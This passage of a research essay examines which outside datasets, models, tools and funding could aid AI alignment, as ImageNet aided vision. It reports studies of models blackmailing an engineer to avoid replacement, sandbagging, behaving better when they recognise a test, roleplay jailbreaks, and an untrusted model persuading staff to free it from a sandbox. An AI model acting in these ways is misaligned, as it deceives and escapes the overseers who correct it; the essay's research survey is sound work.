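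### Why resources might cross more easily

One explanation for the majority is that somebody else had already paid for the resources, which would have been expensive to replace. Gamers bought the chips, and Canadian law required the translations. Outsiders' ideas also had sponsors, since the telephone company employed Shannon and RAND employed Bellman, but the ideas were cheaper to replace. A few clever people reproduced the method in Linnainmaa's master's thesis, while replacing the structures in the Protein Data Bank would have cost billions of dollars.

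The resources also differ in cost. The four marked "yes" were far too expensive for machine learning researchers to make themselves. Those marked "no" include arXiv and Common Crawl, which were cheap by comparison. Outside resources therefore seem to be decisive when they are expensive, and ideas are rarely expensive.

A resource also only has to be in a usable format. IBM had to match the English and French sentences in the Canadian Hansard, but the people who produced the record did not need to understand statistics. A good resource can go unused if its format is wrong. By the 1990s engineers had programs that calculated derivatives automatically, many of them for Fortran. Yet as late as 2014, Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that machine learning researchers made little use of such tools. Many still worked out derivatives by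 hand.

Finally, people can use a resource without accepting the theory behind it. Many psychologists gave up the theory of memory that WordNet's hierarchy came from, and this made no difference to anyone labelling photographs. Adopting a new method is harder, because people may have to abandon skills they spent years acquiring. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Those who were already successful, or belonged to established teams, were slower to move to deep learning. After 2012, scientists who stuck closely to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but receive fewer citations.

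Deep learning came from insiders, so this is only indirect evidence about outsiders, who presumably find it even harder to persuade people. People also need some persuading to use a resource. ImageNet was free, but most researchers ignored it until its makers organised a competition.

### Forgotten failures and late arrivals

Few people write the history of a dataset that no one used or a computer that no one bought. Such failures do not change the count of decisive contributions, but they matter to anyone using that count to choose between pursuing an idea and building a resource. An idea could still be the better choice if far more resources than ideas failed, and nobody knows how many of each did.

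Ideas that arrive late are a bigger problem for the count. Bellman's theory took more than 30 years to become Q-learning, and the Bradley-Terry model was 65 years old when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it in 2017 to train programs on human preferences. By the time an idea arrives, it may have an insider's name. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes backpropagation as reverse-mode differentiation "rebranded", and calls automatic differentiation perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in science. The table credits outsiders with automatic differentiation, but there are probably other outside ideas that historians have not traced. Five more ideas marked at least "possibly" would bring ideas level with resources in the middle column.

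Eight of the ten ideas date from 1982 or earlier. Perhaps newer ideas from outside have yet to influence machine learning, so a count made in 2026 understates them. Or perhaps the field had so few researchers in its early decades that it had to borrow ideas, and now produces most of its own. The dates fit both explanations. Resources can also take decades to have an effect, as the first AlphaFold came almost 50 years after the Protein Data Bank was founded.

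### Do resources contain ideas?

Resources can be hard to separate from ideas. WordNet's hierarchy came from a theory of how people remember. Fei-Fei Li's decision to collect millions of pictures when others used thousands was surely an idea, and perhaps a more important one than any change to a network's design. On this view, outsiders' resources outnumber their ideas only because the ideas within those resources have not been counted.

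A funder can also supply an idea along with the money. In Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes the US Air Force grant that supported his work with Sutton from 1977. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, believed that neurons try to maximise pleasure, and the project's purpose was to find out whether his theory had any merit. Barto and Sutton dropped parts of the theory but kept the principle that a system should maximise reward, whereas most methods of the time corrected errors.

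A contribution can fairly be called a resource if people can use it while rejecting its makers' theory, and an idea if they can't. WordNet is clearly a resource, since AlexNet needed its categories only as a plain list. The Bradley-Terry model is an idea, because anyone who trains a chatbot with the formula assumes that preferences follow it. Klopf's grant should count as both, a resource for its money and an idea for its theory.

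Li's decision to collect far more data was an idea about how to do research, but she was an insider, as were Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who argued for larger collections of text. Counting it as an idea would therefore add only to the insiders' total. Miller is a partial exception because he also insisted on scale, but he wanted it to test theories of memory, and Li had her own reasons for wanting more pictures.

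The separation between ideas and resources is weakest where a resource affects how researchers judge methods. Dotan and Milli argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) that ImageNet changed how researchers measured success as well as which method won. Researchers who compare methods only on ImageNet will choose one that needs a great deal of data, although a different method might work better for a hospital with a thousand scans. The people who posted the photographs didn't propose a learning method, but a competition built on so many pictures favoured neural networks.

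This is a good reason not to call resources neutral, but it hardly changes the count. DARPA's contests are the entry most likely to move, since they came with a view about how to judge research. If they are counted as ideas, 7 of the 11 entries in the middle column are still resources under the training rule. Resources would lose their majority only if two more of the eight moved, and a photograph or a protein structure does not seem to contain a theory of learning.

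## Data and benchmarks for alignment

If outsiders have helped machine learning mainly by supplying resources, alignment researchers might first look for a dataset that could do for alignment what ImageNet did for computer vision. ImageNet met three conditions. Researchers agreed that the goal was to name the object in a photograph. Ordinary people could supply the labels cheaply. And the score tracked what researchers wanted, because networks that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other vision tasks.

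ImageNet met these conditions only roughly, as its wrong labels show. They are all harder to meet for alignment, because people disagree about values, many judgements need expertise, and a model that gives the right answer in a test may act differently elsewhere.

### Opinion surveys

Political scientists use the World Values Survey to ask people around the world what they value. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the survey began in 1981 and has completed seven rounds in more than 100 countries, mostly through face-to-face interviews. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the latest round, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries. Like the Protein Data Bank, the survey was expensive to make and would exist even if AI did not.

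Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, turned such surveys into a test called GlobalOpinionQA. The team, at Anthropic, took 353 questions from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. For each question they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people in a country who chose them. The similarity between model m and country c is the average over all n questions:

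S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − distance(P_m, P_c)]

The distance (the Jensen-Shannon distance) is zero if the two sets of percentages are identical and grows as they diverge.

The Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. On some questions, its answers were also far more one-sided than people's. Given a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

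Surveys do not give developers one agreed set of answers for a model to match, because Americans and Russians answer differently. A developer could match the model to each user's country, but national averages hide disagreements within each country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) therefore uses the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, to compare models with people of different social backgrounds as well as nationalities. Better data of this kind would still not show whether a chatbot should share the majority's opinion.

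The scores are also unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to 12 models while varying the random seed and the wording and tone of the prompt. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

The two terms in brackets are the standard deviations of one model's answers when only the seed or only the prompt changes. The denominator is the spread between models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences the test was supposed to detect. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries.

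The 42% is probably somewhat too high. If the three terms are 0.3, 0.8 and 1, the formula gives 1.1. But independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so the usual way to combine them is √(0.3² + 0.8²), which gives 0.85.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) found that the phrasing of the task also affects how closely a model's answers match people's. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4. When the prompt was in English and named no country, GPT-5.4's answers differed from those of people in the countries studied by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to answer as a person from the country cut the gap to 0.31, and asking it to predict such a person's answer cut it to 0.27. The model could predict opinions that it did not otherwise express, so a good score may reflect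 knowledge of a country rather than agreement with its people.

Survey answers may also make poor training data. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that training on the World Values Survey can make a model's answers for different cultures more alike and damage its factual knowledge.

### Preferences across countries

Companies train chatbots on people's choices between answers, but those people are often a small or unrepresentative group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on a wider group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked to some of 21 language models and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". University of Oxford researchers led the project, with co-authors from other universities and AI companies, so PRISM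 is mostly the work of insiders, who borrowed their methods from social science.

The labels were cheap, at about 23p in participant pay per rated answer. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750 for 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers.

PRISM's participants disagreed about which values were right for a model, and about whether its values should match theirs at all. Before their conversations with models, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. A model's values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

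The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who did the rating. One Google model fell four places among participants in the United States, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model would win 45% of the time against three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by chance. People's tastes therefore overlap, but more than half the time someone would prefer another model. High ratings also don't necessarily mean a model is safe, because participants gave lower ratings to answers that refused a request, and refusing is sometimes right.

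*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes a further problem with the answers that people choose between. The team, mostly at Meta, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers selected to express different values. People's choices varied widely within each country. The answers that 21 language models gave to the same questions in English nearly always expressed secular values and emphasized individual freedom, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

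If a grieving user would like a religious reply but all four answers on offer are secular, the data cannot record that preference, however many raters are hired. Only 15% of sets of four answers produced in the usual way included one with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. The Community Alignment dataset, the main successor to PRISM, contains 233,319 comparisons built with this method. It gives people more varied answers to choose from, but a developer still has to decide what to do when their choices conflict.

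### Moral judgements

People agree about many everyday moral cases, so collections of moral judgements might be a firmer target. ETHICS, a benchmark built by machine learning researchers, tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral norms in short descriptions of everyday situations. Most people can label such cases without training.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 tests of reasoning and knowledge, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

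| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as people would rate it | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
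| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlate strongly with a model's general capabilities. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of about 82%. A company could therefore improve its ETHICS score by building a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, more capable models tended to do worse. These two tests look at how a model behaves, while ETHICS tests whether it knows what people consider wrong, and a model with that knowledge can still behave badly.

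A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A model that cannot recognise cruelty will not reliably avoid it, so developers have reason to check whether it can. ImageNet scores tracked general ability in vision, which was a virtue because researchers wanted that ability. Ren and colleagues object only to counting progress as safety research when larger models would have achieved it anyway.

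A test can also be misleading for comparing models but useful for comparing methods. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, has a 96% correlation with accuracy across language models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it may still show which of two techniques better improves the same model's confidence estimates. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with ability.

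### Legal texts

Laws and treaties are better candidates for an agreed target, because governments have already settled their wording by a recognised procedure. Anthropic has tried this approach on a small scale, training the model in the GlobalOpinionQA study partly on a short list of written principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It included other principles to encourage the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The model's answers were still closest to those of Americans and people in a few similar countries, so the principles did not outweigh the rest of its training, which was mostly in English.

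The main weakness of legal texts as alignment data is that they are expensive to label, since applying a law to a new case usually takes a lawyer. They are also incomplete, because a chatbot can flatter or mislead someone without breaking any law. Court decisions might be more useful than statutes, since a decision typically records the facts of a case, the ruling and the reasons for it.

### Human text and "dataset friendliness"

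Language models can learn from ordinary text without labels. In his 2016 Edge essay, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that it might be simpler to make AI friendly through its datasets than through its algorithms. Language models learn a good deal about right and wrong from human writing, which is presumably why their scores on the ETHICS benchmark rise with general ability. That writing also includes many stories about computers that turn on their makers.

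In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such stories affect behaviour. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories about an AI. In one model's documents the AI behaved badly, and in the other's it behaved well. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

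| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the bad examples had little effect, while the good ones had a large effect. The difference survived later training as a chatbot. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model with bad examples also chose better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

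These tests closely resemble the added documents, and the effect weakens in more realistic settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents. OpenAI added them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that shapes a chatbot, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. Models trained on good and bad examples still scored differently on the original scenarios, but the gap was smaller. In tests of ordinary conversation, models trained on either kind of document generally did about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

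Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for its models, and on stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

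Kutasov and colleagues also trained on scenarios much like the tests. About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well reduced bad behaviour from 22% to only 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, but training on test-like scenarios did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked better. Three million tokens of these had about the same effect on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and they improved behaviour more widely.

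The timing of such data may matter too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments based on a set of written values to about 10% of the documents used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. They compared adding the comments throughout pretraining with adding the same comments only at the end. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, adding them throughout improved results by about 19 percentage points more than adding them at the end. With a smaller model and less text, the difference was only about four points. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting users' attempts to get around safety rules. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that documents added in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, so the best time probably depends on the kind of text and the behaviour.

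The effect can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading company that assigns its ships' crews either by a charter of rules or for profit. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, but in conversation the model endorsed the charter about as often as before. Tests that measure only a model's stated values, as the opinion surveys do, would have missed the change.

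The charter results also suggest that statutes alone might teach a model less than statutes with decided cases. The charter had seven rules, and the team gave worked examples of only five in the later training. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller if the documents described these two rules without showing a model following them.

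Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later training supported the same values as its documents, while the 164 examples contradicted the charter. Text seems to help most when the rest of the training is consistent with it.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post that describes itself as speculative, raises a different objection, that a more capable model might realise its developers had planted stories about trustworthy AI and come to distrust them. None of these experiments tests that possibility.

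Even if dataset friendliness works, outsiders supply only part of the text. People outside the field wrote the web pages, but the documents that improved behaviour most were synthetic, designed by insiders and written by language models.

### Do datasets outlast methods?

One argument for building datasets is that they outlast methods. Some AI safety researchers argued in 2022 that new methods regularly replace old ones, as deep learning replaced most of the computer vision techniques used before AlexNet. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be useful, but could have built a dataset or trained researchers.

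The evidence that datasets outlast methods is mixed. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were still in use more than a decade after their release, and the World Values Survey is older than either. But backpropagation and convolutional networks have lasted longer than ImageNet, and most datasets never become widely used. In alignment, learning from human preferences has outlasted many of the models and datasets used with it. The argument that datasets last longer relies on comparing the ones that survived with all the methods that failed.

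A dataset can also remain in use after it stops being a good test, as CIFAR-10 did. Parts of the same dataset can age differently, as in PRISM. Its ratings apply to answers from models available in late 2023. A year and a half later, Zhang and colleagues showed that those answers were too alike to teach a model the full range of people's values. What PRISM's participants wrote about their own values should remain useful for longer, because data about people probably lasts better than data about particular models.

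### What safety benchmarks leave out

The number of safety benchmarks has grown quickly since 2023, but this may not mean better coverage. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for known risks in predetermined ways. Only two looked for failures nobody had anticipated. This gap would matter less for ImageNet, where mistaking a husky for a wolf does little harm.

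In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result was a simple pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A failure rate is also a poor measure of harm unless researchers know how often the situation arises. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 2% of requests about fraud. That is 20 times per million messages if one message in 1,000 is such a request, but only twice if one in 10,000 is.

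Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for addressing these problems, including estimating how often risky requests occur in real use, justifying any scale of harm and using programs to search for new kinds of failure. They also propose that people outside the laboratories submit failures and get credit for them. Outsiders would be useful in building the data because they use AI systems in ways developers may not have thought of.

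Companies have incentives to do well on these tests whether or not the tests are good. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Their review of about 100 studies also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

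### Tests that models recognise

A language model may notice that a test scenario looks artificial, whereas an image network processes a test picture like any other. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that the company's model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. A good score may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it recognises a test.

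This also complicates the pretraining experiments, because artificial documents about AI safety may teach a model what safety tests look like. OpenAI lists this as one possibility that future research should check.

More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI removes identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and uses another model to look for deception in the new model's reasoning. This method works less well for rare and dangerous situations, such as an AI having a chance to disable its own oversight, because few real conversations contain them.

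### Answers people cannot judge

People cannot label answers cheaply when they cannot tell whether the answers are right. For instance, a model might write a large program with a subtle security flaw that most users could not find. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work scalable oversight.

Researchers can practise checking models' answers on questions that experts can answer but the checkers cannot. GPQA, a set of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, was built partly for this purpose. A non-expert judges a model's answer with help, such as criticism from a second model, and the researchers compare the verdict with the experts' answer.

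Ren and colleagues object that GPQA scores mostly track general ability, and that research on scalable oversight often amounts to getting more questions right. This is a fair criticism of studies that report only the model's accuracy. It applies less to a study that keeps the model's answers fixed and measures how much help improves a non-expert's verdicts on them. Even then, researchers need experts who know the right answers, so they cannot directly test an oversight method on problems that no expert can solve.

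## Models, tools and computing power for alignment research

Besides data, alignment researchers need models to experiment on and tools to examine them with. People who bought hardware to play video games funded the cheap, powerful chips that neural network researchers came to use. The nearest equivalent for alignment is the open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, study and change. Companies mostly fund these models for commercial reasons, such as getting other firms to build products on them.

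### Open-weight models

Someone using a closed model over the internet sends it text and gets text back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some alignment research needs the model's parameters, which this service does not provide. A researcher who has the parameters can record or change the numbers inside the network while it writes an answer, or train the model further.

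Few researchers could afford to build a comparable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used language models in the research itself. In the first half of 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several families of models included an open-weight one, compared with 44.0% of the papers that used a single family. The second figure is a better indication of what researchers prefer, because papers that compare models tend to include some of every kind. Both figures cover all fields. For safety research, *Position* (2025), which argues that the law should require AI companies to release small open models, counts more than 60 studies that used versions of Meta's LLaMA.

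Open-weight models don't count as outside contributions, because their makers, such as Alibaba, Meta and Google, are machine learning insiders. Alignment researchers also depend on these companies' release plans. Among papers that used more than one model family, Llama appeared in 58.7% in 2024 and 41.3% in 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen reached 62.1%. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, researchers could keep using the old ones, but these would soon be out of date.

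Researchers can train their own small models instead of using existing ones, as the team that tested stories about well-behaved AI did. For large models, the main alternative would be for AI companies to let outsiders examine closed models under supervision.

### Qwen's assistant persona in 31 languages

A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but users can ask it to play somebody else, and some do so to get dangerous information. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this difference inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for each token. They then calculated

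v = average activations as the assistant − average activations in character

The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations pushes the model towards its usual manner, and subtracting one pushes it away.

They also tried a gentler method that acts only when the model drifts. It scales v to length one and measures how far the activations h lie along it. If this distance p is below a threshold τ, the program replaces h with

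h + (τ − p) × v

With a threshold of 5, an activation of 3 rises to 5, and an activation of 7 stays the same. This method cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. Three of the five authors worked at Anthropic, which has its own closed models, but the study used open ones, so anyone can repeat the work.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate axis for the assistant persona in each of 31 languages. They compared these with the English axis by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They used Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, and had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the prompts. None of the three gives an AI company as an employer, and Rozen is at a school of education.

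Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other. The other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random error explains little of the Swahili result, because two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. If error were the only difference between English and Swahili, their expected similarity would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

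Yoo and colleagues used the number of pages in Common Crawl as a measure of how much text exists in each language. Similarity to English was generally higher for languages with more pages, but Chinese had a similarity of only 0.62 despite having plenty of text.

Because of these differences, a threshold set from English left the model's ordinary English activations unchanged, but its ordinary activations in all 30 other languages were below the threshold. A safeguard calibrated in English would therefore interfere with normal answers in those languages, most of all in the ones with little text.

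Yoo and colleagues also tested the axis on harmful requests in nine languages, with a prompt that told the model to play an unscrupulous character. The model gave useful help 51.1% of the time. Pushing it strongly towards the assistant cut this to 22.9%, and pushing it away raised it to 57.7%. Pushing away along each language's own axis produced slightly more harmful help than pushing away along the English axis, by 2.1 percentage points. No person checked the translations.

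If Alibaba had not released Qwen's parameters, only its staff could have done this experiment. But the parameters were not enough to explain the result. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the text about AI in Qwen's training data differs between languages, but they cannot check because they do not have the data.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, are a better example of help from outside machine learning. Lean is the one that AI researchers use most. According to slides published by Lean (2026), it began in 2013, when the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura wanted to combine proofs that people write with proofs that programs find. His earlier program, Z3, had found thousands of defects in Microsoft's software, but its proofs could fail after a minor edit to the software. More than 750 people, most of whom wanted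 to check mathematics, have since contributed to Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, which has over 270,000 theorems.

In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result by a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps. Several people have written independent kernels, so a mistake in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that if a language model writes nonsense, the kernel will reject it.

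A recent example concerns zlib, a widely used program for compressing files. An AI rewrote it in Lean and proved that, for every file d up to a chosen size,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

The theorem covers every file, which even a test of a million files cannot do. But it does not require compression to make files smaller, so two programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A machine-checked proof guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one.

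In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. He adds that a proof about a program also relies on a description of the machine that runs it. If the description is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real machine.

### seL4 and the 123 libraries

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known one shows that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), that proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code.

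In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published a much broader but shallower result. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a theorem stating that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs, and the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant, checked them.

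| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 8,700 lines | 239 test programs |
| Property | Follows its full specification | No crash, memory error or failed check |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About a billion lines |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The times are not directly comparable. Fifteen people signed Anthropic's report, which would come to 15 person-months if all of them had worked on it full-time for a month. The seL4 proof also establishes much more than Anthropic's no-crash proofs, since a program can exit normally with the wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simulated computer and do not rule out other bugs. Even so, proofs of this kind clearly take far less work than they used to.

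### Why this does not prove that a model is aligned

The code that runs a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication, and a proof could show that it multiplies correctly. But the same code can run a helpful model or a deceptive one. The models differ in their billions of learned numbers, which no programmer wrote and which have no specification.

Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that no slight change to a particular picture will alter the label the network gives it. Proving that a model pursues what its users intend would require a mathematical definition of that aim. Wayne (2026) makes a similar point about the verification tool TLA+ in *What TLA+ can and can't check*: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

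Proofs can still help with the software around a model. A company might run an untrusted model inside a sandbox, a program that limits which files and networks the model can reach. A proof that the sandbox has no memory errors holds no matter how the model behaves, but the model could still persuade an employee to let it out.

### Tools built for alignment research

Alignment researchers also use tools made specifically for studying and testing language models.

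| Tool | Use | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Recording and changing a model's activations | Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing what parts of a network respond to | Johnny Lin, a software developer |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Studying the activations of large open-weight models on shared computers | A team led from Northeastern University |
| Inspect | Running tests on models and recording the results | UK AI Security Institute |
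| Petri | Having one model question another, and a third score the conversation | Anthropic |

Most of the people who built these tools came from AI research. Nanda had worked at Anthropic, and David Bau, who leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a computer scientist who studies neural networks. Two developers came from other parts of the software industry. Lin had been an engineer at Apple, and J.J. Allaire, who led the work on Inspect, had founded RStudio, a company that makes software for statisticians. Both brought general software skills, but they were building tools for AI researchers from the start.

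Unsurprisingly, insiders made these tools, since hardly anyone else wants to record a language model's activations. Most also took few resources to make. One person could write the first version of TransformerLens, and someone else could have written something similar, so such tools are convenient in the way NumPy was. The National Deep Inference Fabric is harder to replace because it provides computers that many universities could not afford.

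AI companies give away some of their own tools. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's outputs for the year, including Petri and a set of programs for tracing a model's internal calculations.

### Computing power and money

Each of the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet had 3 gigabytes of memory. Storing the parameters of Qwen3-32B at the usual precision takes 64 gigabytes, about as much as 21 of those cards could hold. The study in 31 languages only had to run the model, and training a large model takes far more memory. Alignment researchers also have to compete with AI companies for chips.

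Some funders offer computing power along with money. The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the fund at over £27 million, of which OpenAI gave about £5.6 million. Most projects get between £50,000 and £1 million, with computing power if they need it. The fund covers fields such as economic theory, cognitive science and cryptography, so it partly pays for ideas from outsiders.

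The Canadian part of the scheme gives four projects $165,000 each for a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In one project, which may produce an outside resource, Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto plans to train models on simulated particle physics data. Researchers know exactly what process produced simulated data, unlike web text, so they can check whether a model has learned that process.

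The research organisation FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025, mainly from foundations and a fund backed by AI companies (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Sequent, a new nonprofit that plans to work on the theory of alignment, is seeking $100 million to $150 million in initial funding (Clark, *Import AI 461*). The AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for training open-weight models on its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

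These sums are tiny compared with commercial spending. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, which Nvidia earned from data centres about every 45 minutes in its latest quarter. AI companies also do alignment research on their own computers, but Arb Research roughly estimates that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at each of five large companies. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power.

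Most alignment grants, unlike the money that paid for gaming chips, exist because a funder decided that alignment was important, and they could end if the funder changed their mind.

### Do shared resources speed up capabilities just as much?

A researcher can use an open-weight model to study deception or to build a better coding agent. Inspect can test a model's programming ability as easily as its honesty. Lean's kernel checks proofs automatically, which makes it useful for training models to reason. Critics can therefore object that sharing such models and tools advances AI capabilities at least as much as safety.

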